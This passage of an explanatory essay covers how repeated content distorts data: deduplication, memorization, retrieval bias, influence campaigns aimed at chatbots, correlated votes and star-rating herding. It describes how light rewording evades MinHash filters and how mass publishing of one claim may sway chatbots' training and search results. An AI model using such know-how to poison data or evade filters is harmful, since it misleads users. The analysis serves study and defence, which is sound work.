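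For near-copies, many developers use a method called MinHash. It splits each document into all its runs of, say, five consecutive words. The overlap *s* between two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so the program gives each page a set of short fingerprints and looks for pages with a fingerprint in common. With the settings in *FineWeb2* (2025), which are 14 fingerprints based on eight runs each, the formula is:

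**chance of detecting a pair = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴**

The program has a 92% chance of detecting two pages that overlap by 80%, but only a 5% chance if they overlap by 50%. Light rewording can prevent detection, because each replaced word changes up to five runs of words. If someone replaces one word in ten at random, the overlap falls to about 42% and the chance of detection to about 1%.

Such near-copies still help a model memorize a passage. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further trained four small language models on text that included artificial passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then tested how well the models had memorized each passage. A near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added at least 60% as much memorization as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much.

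Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens.

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases added to memorization mainly through the words they shared with the original, not through their meaning. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning increasingly change them in the same way during training. Shilov and colleagues used small models and tested memory for exact wording, so the two findings are compatible. If the 2026 finding holds for today's largest models, 1,000 rewordings of a claim give them little new to learn, and a filter that compares wording won't remove the repeats.

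Removing every duplicate isn't always best. FineWeb2 found that the benefit of deduplication varied widely between languages. Repeating some documents, based partly on how many duplicates each originally had, improved models further. The number of copies may therefore be a sign of a page's quality, as popularity sometimes is.

Waight and colleagues tested whether copied material changes a model's answers as well as the text it can reproduce. They gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on Chinese news that the state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers varied the number and type of articles, not how often a claim appeared, so the articles' slant may explain the result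 better than repetition does.

### Repetition in the pages a chatbot retrieves

Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. This is called **retrieval-augmented generation**, and it gives copied text a second way to influence them.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and asked which fact was right. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally favoured the agency. The researchers then added a second copy of the user's table:

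- **The same user twice.** The user's answer gained about 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models now favoured it.
- **Two different users, in separate tables.** The gain was about 34 points, and again every model switched.
- **Two different users, named above a single table.** The gain was only about 6 points, and the models stayed with the agency.

A second user adds at least weak evidence, but a second copy of the same user's table adds none. The models nevertheless responded almost entirely to how often the text appeared and very little to how many people it came from. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. For one small model, further training combined with an instruction to consider the sources cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

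The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer chatbot that reasons about its sources may do better. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting the duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, but that real search results are much harder to clean.

### Publishing in bulk to influence chatbots

If repetition sways chatbots, someone could try to influence them by publishing the same claim on many sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was doing this. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) states that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. *Russian disinformation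 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) states that the network's sites, about 150 in all, collected material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing original content. Critics call the tactic "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which only 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites.

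All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from NewsGuard's questions or from questions written to match obscure Pravda stories, and none from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably **data voids**, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Thirteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but a much larger study also found low rates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

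Rates are much higher when researchers look for data voids on purpose. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, did so in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested claims in about 70% of 128 answers, though often with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. One question was whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. Claude answered that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, so the reports amounted to one source. Mistral answered "Yes" in one attempt, without a caveat.

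Data voids and mass publication can also work together. An article in Lawfare argues that false stories spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up on topics where little else has been published. But none of these audits varied the number of copies while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether 150 sites influence a chatbot more than one site would if it were the claim's only source.

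Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain every citation of Russian sources. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so citing such a source doesn't necessarily mean repeating a false claim.

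Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to keep their claims out. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for one answer, down from 30 of 34. Claude's answers agreed with the contested claims about as often as before, although the test was too small to detect a modest change. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

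## How dependence between people shrinks a large sample

Five hundred web pages that all copy one article count as one source. Votes and ratings usually fall between that extreme and full independence, because other people's choices influence many voters without fully determining their votes. Even slight influence can remove most of the information in a large sample, and a short formula gives the size of the loss.

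### Ten thousand votes worth 99

Suppose *n* people each estimate the same thing. Each estimate has variance *s*², which measures how widely it could vary, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. An *r* of 0 means that knowing one person's error doesn't help us predict another's, and an *r* of 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance *rs*². To get the average, we divide the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*²:

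**variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]**

An average of *m* independent judgements has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would give an equally precise average:

**effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]**

With 10,000 votes and a correlation of 0.01, this is 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99.

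| Number of votes | Effective size if r = 0.001 | If r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people vote. When *r* is 0.01, the limit is 100. We can think of each person's error as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Averaging many votes cancels the individual parts but doesn't reduce the shared part.

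A correlation of 0.01 between voters is too small for anyone to notice. If votes are equally likely to go either way, two voters agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. But this correlation widens the margin of error on 10,000 votes from about 1 percentage point to about 10.

An analyst can't detect this from the votes alone. The shared error moves everyone in the same direction, so it hardly changes how much the votes differ from one another, and a margin of error calculated from those differences will still be 1 point. Estimating *r* requires several separate runs, like the worlds in Music Lab, or some other way to tell imitation from independent agreement.

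In the Pólya urn, the correlation between any two draws is 1/3. A million downloads that followed the urn's rule would therefore give no more information about the appeal of two apps than three independent choices would.

This ceiling doesn't apply to every kind of dependence. If 10,000 voters are 5,000 couples and partners always vote alike, their votes are equivalent to 5,000 independent ones, and doubling the number of couples would double that. When correlations differ between pairs, *r* in the formula is their average, which falls as more couples join the crowd. It doesn't fall when everyone responds to the same thing, such as a score that the first few voters largely determined.

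### Lost precision and bias

Suppose a site could run the same vote in 100 parallel worlds, and 60% of users would approve of a post if they judged it without seeing other votes. Chance differences in the early votes push approval to 70% in some worlds and 50% in others. The average over all the worlds is still 60%, so each result is imprecise but not biased.

Now suppose that people who dislike such posts rarely open them, so the results centre on 75% instead. Running more worlds would average out the luck but leave the 15-point bias. Collecting more votes within one world would remove neither the luck nor the bias.

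Herding can cause both problems. In the experiment by Muchnik and his colleagues, planted upvotes raised comments' scores, but planted downvotes had no lasting effect. Influence that works mainly in one direction pushes scores the same way in every world. Star averages can stay biased in the long run for similar reasons.

Bias can also come entirely from who ends up in the data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error this causes:

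**sample average − population average = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ**

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers across the population. The **data defect correlation**, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to be included.

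The error equals the covariance between people's answers and their inclusion in the sample, divided by the fraction of the population sampled, *f* = *n*/*N*. That covariance is ρ × σ × √[*f*(1 − *f*)], and dividing it by *f* gives the formula. The formula holds without random sampling, but only if people's recorded answers are correct.

Using a large survey of the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's statements that they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to be in the data. With the same ρ, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be wrong by 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people is typically about as accurate. Yet the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox,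 because more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

Even if a database includes 80% of a country's people, its average is only about as accurate as that of a random sample of 1,600 when ρ is 0.05.

### The vaccination surveys

Analysts can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the right answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, could do so because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared three online surveys with these counts:

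| Survey | Approximate responses each time | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4 points |

Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's weekly estimate in April was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. This figure accounts for bias, so it differs from the effective sample size in the correlation formula.

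The errors in the large surveys came from selection, not herding. The surveys asked respondents whether they had been vaccinated, so there was no popular opinion to follow. Someone who got the vaccine because all their neighbours did would still be right to answer yes.

Facebook's respondents were better educated than the population, and the survey didn't adjust for education or race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the survey's weighted sample in late March but 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination badly. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural residence also mattered, but neither large survey asked about party.

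The CDC's counts may contain errors too, though the researchers allowed for errors of up to 10%. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC's figure, so a small survey is not automatically a good one. Axios-Ipsos recruited people more carefully, and supplied tablets and internet access to those who had none.

Meng's formula doesn't measure the effect of herding on people's answers. If every eligible person voted on a post, *n* would equal *N* and the formula would give an error of zero, even if herding had moved the result far from what people would have said on their own.

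### Seeing other people's estimates

The correlation formula also treats the quality of each judgement as fixed. But people who learn what others think may judge better, which could offset some of the lost independence.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich, split into groups of 12 (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid the students for accuracy, so the students had no financial reason to agree with each other.

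When students saw others' estimates, the range of their answers narrowed greatly, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range, and the students became more confident than when they saw no estimates.

A simple identity helps to explain these results:

**squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates**

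Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. Their average is 90. After seeing each other's guesses, they change their own to 85, 90 and 95. The average is still 90, but the guesses are now closer together and the right answer is outside their range.

Each person in this example is also closer to the truth than before, or about as close, and their average squared error has fallen from 367 to 117. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis by Farrell which found that individuals' errors in Zurich also fell when they saw others' estimates.

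The title of Lorenz and colleagues' paper is somewhat misleading, because the groups' averages didn't get worse. According to a footnote, their error fell slightly. Part of that improvement may be an accident of the design, since a few enormous guesses inflated the averages that students saw. This pulled up the other guesses, most of which were too low. The clearest harm was that the students' agreement could mislead anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

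### When accurate people move less

Becker's dissertation also describes a larger experiment, which Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. In it, 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most were in networks of 40. Each person first estimated alone, then revised their estimate twice after seeing the average estimate of their neighbours in the network.

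In the decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, seeing others' estimates cut the error of the group's mean by 10% and that of its median by 12%. Individuals' errors fell by 23%. In control groups, where people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, individuals' errors fell by only 3% and the groups' averages didn't change significantly.

The groups improved because accurate people revised their estimates less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and three people guess 100, 60 and 50, for an average of 70. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 70. But if the accurate person moves only a tenth of the way, the group's average rises to 76. In the experiment, people with larger errors made larger revisions, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person was from their neighbours' average.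 Becker reports that Madirolas and de Polavieja found the same tendency in the Zurich data. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, they propose using this tendency to get better estimates from a group.

In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest, and the group followed that person. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the other way. Overall, the error did not reliably fall.

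Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect gains like those in the decentralised networks. This is plausible, but the gains are modest. The standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, so an analyst who judged the mean's accuracy by how closely people agreed would think it had improved about four times as much as it had.

### Voting in turn

On most websites, people see what others think before they record their own opinion. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) ran eight laboratory sessions, each with 30 questions, in which people took turns choosing between two answers. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when participants couldn't see earlier answers, and in 160 when they could see how many people had chosen each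 answer.

Individuals nevertheless did better on average when they saw the counts. For example, if 60% of the people in each of ten groups answer correctly alone, all ten majorities are right. If they see the counts, eight groups might end up 90% right and two only 10% right. The share of correct individuals would rise to 74%, but two majorities would be wrong.

A second experiment, run online, included groups of 100. On easy questions, later participants eventually outvoted early mistakes. On difficult questions, a mistaken early majority persisted even after 100 people had answered, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI.

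Influence sometimes helped on questions that most people got wrong alone. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on 30% of these questions when voters saw the counts and 9% when they didn't. A large group voting independently will almost certainly get such a question wrong, but if voters see the counts, a few lucky early votes can lead the group to the right answer. Frey and van de Rijt found no such benefit in the small online groups, and they had designed the experiments mainly to study easier questions.

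Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, offer a model that accounts for several of these results:

**chance of answering correctly = (1 − w) × I + w × S(x)**

*I* is the chance that a person would be right when deciding alone, *w* is the weight they give to others, and *x* is the share of others who are right. The function *S*(*x*) = *x*² / [*x*² + (1 − *x*)²] exaggerates the majority's share, so a 60% majority counts as 69%.

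If each person alone has a 60% chance of being right (*I*) and the weight they give to others' answers (*w*) is 0.3, a large group settles at about 65% right. If *w* is 0.8, the group settles at either 91% or 14%, depending on whether it starts above or below about 47%. When 100 people all answer alone first, the chance that the group starts below 47% is under 1%. When people answer in turn, there is a 35% chance that most of the first three are wrong. Early voters in Yang and Grenier's model give less weight to others than later voters do, which offers some protection, but wrong majorities are still more common than when everyone answers alone first.

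### When influence helps

Social influence is most likely to improve a group's estimate when people first make their own estimates, then have equal influence on each other, and those who know more stick to their estimates. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) interprets earlier research as supporting much the same procedure, but warns that a group usually has to turn its estimate into a decision, and a more accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a better decision.

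Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, considers centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. Equal influence helps little if nearly everyone starts with the same mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups easily go wrong on questions with one compelling but false answer. In an experiment by Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, people conformed more on challenging tasks and copied more in larger groups.

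A public vote count on a website meets few of the conditions under which influence helps. People vote one after another, usually after seeing the score, and the first few voters can influence everyone who comes later, much like the central person in Becker's networks. Hiding the score until each person had voted would make the votes more independent, though early votes would still affect which posts people saw if the site ranked posts by votes.

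## What star ratings measure when raters see earlier ratings

A voter who disagrees with the crowd has to either join it or oppose it, but someone giving a star rating can compromise. A diner who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars might see an average of 4.5 on the page and give it four. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, treat each rating as a mixture:

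**rating given = influence × average on display + (1 − influence) × latent rating**

The **latent rating** is the rating a person would give without seeing anyone else's. Influence runs from 0, for someone who ignores the display, to 1, for someone who repeats it. If the diner's influence is 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6 stars, which rounds to four on a site that accepts only whole stars.

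### Where the average settles

Suppose the display reads *x*. The next person's rating will, on average, be:

**expected next rating = mean influence × x + mean of [(1 − influence) × latent rating]**

If this is above *x*, new ratings tend to pull the display up, and if it is below *x*, they tend to pull it down. The display can settle only where the two are equal. Solving for that value gives:

**long-run average = mean of [(1 − influence) × latent rating] / (1 − mean influence)**

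This is a weighted average of people's latent ratings, in which people count for less the more they follow the display. It can also be written as the true mean (the average latent rating) plus or minus an error:

**long-run average = true mean − Cov(influence, latent rating) / (1 − mean influence)**

The covariance, Cov, is positive if people with high latent ratings are more easily influenced than others, and negative if they are less easily influenced.

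For example, a product rated on a scale from 0 to 1 might have two equal groups of raters. Enthusiasts have a latent rating of 0.9 and an influence of 0.2, while critics have a latent rating of 0.5 and an influence of 0.6. The true mean is 0.70 and the mean influence is 0.4. The covariance is the mean of the products, 0.24, minus the product of the means, 0.28, or −0.04. The displayed rating therefore settles at 0.70 + 0.04/0.6, or about 0.77.

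| Group | Latent rating | Influence | Rating given when the display reads 0.767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.873 |
| Critics | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.660 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.767 |

Critics soften their ratings more than enthusiasts do, so in the long run each enthusiast affects the average twice as much as each critic. On a one-to-five-star scale, a product that deserves 3.8 ends up with about 4.1, and collecting more ratings would not correct this.

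### When averages correct themselves

The error disappears when how strongly raters are influenced is uncorrelated with their latent ratings. Earlier models assumed that everyone was equally influenced, but Kontalexi and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. Some raters can follow the displayed ratings closely while others ignore them, as long as both groups like the product equally on average.

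Self-correction can still be slow. If the first ten ratings leave the displayed rating far from its long-run value, the share of that gap remaining by the thousandth rating is about 1% with no influence, 6% with a mean influence of 0.4, and 40% with a mean influence of 0.8. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) compared later ratings of the same beer after a very high or a very low first rating. The second rating was half a standard deviation higher after the high one, and the effect was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings. This fits either a slow return to the true mean or a permanent error.

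Influence and latent ratings are probably correlated on some sites. A summary of research in GfK MIR (2013), a marketing journal, reports that people who post ratings less often are more positive and tend to follow the crowd, while frequent posters are more negative and try to stand out. In that case, the covariance is positive and the displayed average settles too low. If the enthusiasts and critics in the example swapped their levels of influence, the long-run average would be 0.63 instead of 0.77. But occasional posters may be more positive partly because they follow high averages, so their latent ratings could be less favourable than the ratings they post.

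Since the error differs between products, the site can also rank two products in the wrong order. A rival with a true mean of 0.74 whose raters are all equally influenced would settle at a displayed rating of 0.74. The site would rank it below the first product, displayed at 0.77, even though people like the rival more.

### One product, two possible averages

So far, we have treated the displayed rating's influence as fixed for each person, but it may also depend on how far that rating is from their own opinion. Someone who loved a hotel with a two-star average might dismiss the average as unreliable, or might wonder whether they had been lucky with their room.

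Kontalexi and colleagues proved that if people are less influenced the further the display is from their own view, it can settle at only one value. If they are more influenced, there may be several. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite rule for its simulations, but the settings listed in the methods section agree with the proof.)

For example, suppose half of a film's viewers have a latent rating of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The displayed rating has an influence of 0.2 on viewers whose latent rating is within 0.4 of it, and 0.8 on the rest. Once the displayed rating is above 0.5, viewers who disliked the film move most of the way towards it, and it settles at 0.74. Once it is below 0.5, those who liked the film do the same, and it settles at 0.26. The mean latent rating is 0.5, but the film ends up with about four stars or about two, depending on its first few ratings.

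In the paper's simulations, two stable averages appeared only when opinion was sharply divided. Kontalexi and colleagues didn't test the model on real ratings, so it is unclear how common products with two stable averages are. For these products, a few fake early ratings may determine which average the ratings settle at, whereas the effect of fake ratings eventually fades if there is only one stable average.

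### Fans buy first

The influence model assumes that raters arrive in random order, but people choose what to buy, and the first buyers of a novel are often fans of its author. If 100 fans give it an average of 4.6 stars and the next 900 readers give it an average of 3.8, its overall average falls from 4.6 to 3.88. The curve would look similar if the early ratings had been high by luck and later ratings had slowly pulled the average down, but in this example no rater was influenced by anyone else's rating.

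Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, looked for this pattern in Amazon's reviews of 2,203 hardback books. Averages fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no significant trend for the rest. The curve they fitted to all the books together starts at an average of about 4.3 stars and declines towards 3.9, with half of the drop in the first four to five weeks. Successive averages for a book share most of their ratings, so a chance drift can look like a trend, and the 71% and 18% may be too high. Ratings were more likely to fall when the author had published more books before, which is better evidence for the role of fans.

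For 427 books, the average rating fell below its long-run level from about the sixth week to the nineteenth, by a mean of 0.16 stars, and then recovered. Li and Hitt argue that the fans' ratings persuaded people to buy books that didn't suit them, and that those people then gave low ratings. Readers who had allowed for the fans' enthusiasm wouldn't have made this mistake.

A product's reputation can also change its ratings by changing who buys it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, give an example with a free product of low quality. People's tastes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and those with tastes above zero like the product:

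- **If everyone believes it is good,** everyone tries it and half of the reviews are positive.
- **If everyone believes it is bad,** only people with tastes above zero try it, and all the reviews are positive.

The same product, with only honest reviews, scores 50% in one case and 100% in the other. Earlier reviews affect only who buys in this model, and only what people say in Kontalexi and colleagues' model. On a real site, they can affect both at once.

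Acemoglu and colleagues proved that readers can allow for this selection if they see every earlier decision in order and know how tastes are distributed, provided that some people would buy the product whatever its reputation. A summary such as the share of positive reviews is less reliable. If a bad product could score anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on who bought it, and a good one anywhere from 80% to 100%, readers couldn't tell from a score of 85% which it was. The proof also assumes that readers reason perfectly, and Li and Hitt's evidence suggests they don't.

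### Unlucky products stay unlucky

Selection can push average ratings down as well as up. In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Le Mens and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages attract more new ratings than items with low ones. Their simulations showed that this makes averages too low overall, especially for items with few ratings.

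Imagine 100 cafés that all deserve three stars. By luck, half get a first rating of five and half get a one. Customers go to the first group, and their ratings bring its averages back towards three. Nobody tries the second group, so those cafés stay at one. The average across all 100 cafés is then about two stars, which is too low because a high first rating tends to attract the raters who correct it, while a low one keeps them away.

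By contrast, in the model in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019), selection biases ratings upwards, and more so for niche products. The two results are compatible. A niche product's buyers like that kind of thing more than most people do, which raises its ratings, but the product may still be stuck with a low average if its first few buyers were unlucky. An analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel.

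When tastes differ, even an accurate average may not help a particular buyer. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone had the same ranking of the products. When a product's value depended on the type of consumer, ratings did not change average earnings but shifted money towards whichever type the early ratings had favoured.

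### Who bothers to leave a rating

Most customers never rate what they buy, so a site can change its scores by asking more of them for ratings. In October 2019 Steam, a large online shop for computer games, began asking players to review games they had recently played. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) inferred that the request appeared after about three hours of play, and compared reviews written just before and just after that mark. Their data covered 21.6 million reviews of 315 games.

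After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above three hours as just below. The gap between the two sides in the share of positive reviews also grew by 6.6 percentage points. Players on both sides saw the same scores for the same games, so herding is an unlikely explanation. The request evidently brought in players who were happier than those who reviewed without being asked.

It also made scores slower to show that a game had got worse. When applied to reviews just above three hours, a label with fixed percentage boundaries, like Steam's own, changed in response to 42% of downturns before the change and 12% after it. This is partly because the same change in the odds of a positive review moves a score of 90% only about half as far as a score of 80%. The larger number of reviews made up for most of the lost information, so the researchers recommend recalibrating the labels.

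Earlier ratings can affect who leaves a rating. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) used eBay data and found that after a seller with a good record received a negative rating, other buyers became more likely to leave one too. The increase was larger for buyers who had had a bad experience. A run of complaints about such a seller may look like copying, although each buyer is describing a real problem they might otherwise not have reported.

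### Raters who exaggerate

Some people may give a more extreme rating than they believe in order to move the average. The arithmetic gives them a reason to:

**change in the average = (new rating − current average) / number of ratings including the new one**

If nine people have given a café an average of four stars and a tenth thinks it deserves three, an honest rating lowers the average by only 0.1, while a one-star rating lowers it by 0.3. If 99 people have already given it the same average, even a one-star rating lowers it by 0.03. The temptation to exaggerate therefore grows as the person's influence on the average shrinks.

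*Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization* (2008) found that Amazon ratings deviate more from the displayed average as the number of ratings grows. Raters may be exaggerating, or it may be that once a product has hundreds of ratings, only people who strongly disagree with the average bother to add another.

Zhang, Zhao and Lui (2017), in *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems*, analyzed 42 million ratings from Amazon and the travel site TripAdvisor. For products with an overall average of about three stars, the next rating generally rose with the average of the earlier ones. But new ratings were higher than this trend predicts when the earlier average was below 1.8, and lower when it was above 4.6.

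Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a **contrast effect**, in which a product that falls far short of expectations seems worse than it is, and one that far exceeds them seems better. Selection could produce the same pattern, because a terrible average puts off everyone except people confident of liking the product. The method also creates some contrast automatically. If a product's four ratings average three stars and the first two were fives, the last two must average one. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration is therefore weak. A more direct test would be to record people's private ratings, show them the average, and check whether they then exaggerate their ratings away from it.

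### Removing the influence

Some earlier methods for removing influence needed to know people's latent ratings, which ordinary sites don't record. Zhang and colleagues try to estimate them from the same 42 million ratings. Their model predicts each rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = rater's usual generosity + quality as this rater experienced it + effect of earlier ratings**

The last term depends on how many earlier ratings there were, how easily the rater is influenced, and the gap between the average of those ratings and the quality the rater experienced. The program estimates the shape of this effect from the data and gives recent ratings more weight in the average. It then leaves out the last term to estimate the ratings people would have given on their own.

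When Zhang and colleagues included the effect of earlier ratings in their model, the squared error of its predictions was 3% to 13% lower than that of a similar model that ignored them. They also tested the corrected estimates on products' first ratings, which no earlier rating could have influenced, and the typical error fell by only 1% to 2%. Corrections to individual products can be much larger. For example, two films with average ratings of 3.2 and 4.9 both had an estimated underlying quality of about four stars.

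That last estimate has no independent check, and the method depends on strong assumptions. It treats a product's quality as constant and does not model how earlier ratings change who buys or who responds. A film that drew the wrong audience and one whose ratings were lowered by herding could therefore receive the same correction. Even the first ratings are an imperfect test, since Li and Hitt's findings suggest that many come from fans.

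The learned effect was close to zero for some very large gaps between expectation and experience. If people really stick to their own opinions in such cases, one product is less likely to have two stable average ratings. But such gaps were rare, and the fitting procedure pulls estimates based on little data towards zero.

A newer method from Liu and colleagues gives less weight to helpfulness votes that follow the majority and also corrects for position. The earlier methods they review could not do both at once. The new method may also give less weight to people who agree with the majority for good reasons of their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studies community moderation, in which users rate notes, and proves that when raters conform strategically, matrix factorization gives biased estimates of a note's quality and the minority looks smaller than it is.

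More ratings may not solve this problem, even if every rater is honest. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves that when ratings depend on both quality and ideology, two different quality rankings can produce exactly the same ratings. Suppose each rating equals a note's quality plus the rater's leaning times the note's slant. Note A has quality 3 and slant +1, and note B has quality 2 and slant −1, so a neutral rater, whose leaning is zero, rates them 3 and 2. The ratings would be the same if A's quality were 2, B's were 3, and every rater's leaning were one unit higher. An analyst needs information from outside the ratings, such as which raters are neutral, to tell which note is better.

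## What search volumes and social media counts measure

A star rating at least records an opinion, but a search records only that someone typed certain words, and the analyst has to infer why. The search log looks the same whether a person who searches for "flu symptoms" has a fever, has a sick child, or has only read an alarming article about flu.

Google Flu Trends, which Google ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known attempt to measure something from searches. Its estimates were close to the official figures at first but later far too high, and researchers still disagree about why.

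### From searches to flu estimates

Doctors across the United States report to the CDC what percentage of their visits are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes these figures after a delay of one to two weeks. Google tried to estimate them with a delay of about a day.

Its engineers started with the 50 million most common queries. They calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in nine regions from 2003 to 2007 and checked how closely that share followed the CDC's figures. Adding together the 45 best-matching queries gave the best estimates. They then fitted a straight line between the log odds that a search was one of the 45 and the log odds that a doctor's visit was for flu-like illness.

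Suppose the line has a slope of 1, and that in a normal week 1,000 searches in a million are flu-related and 2% of visits are for flu-like illness. If worried but healthy people add another 1,000 flu-related searches, the estimate rises to about 4%, even though nobody else has fallen ill.

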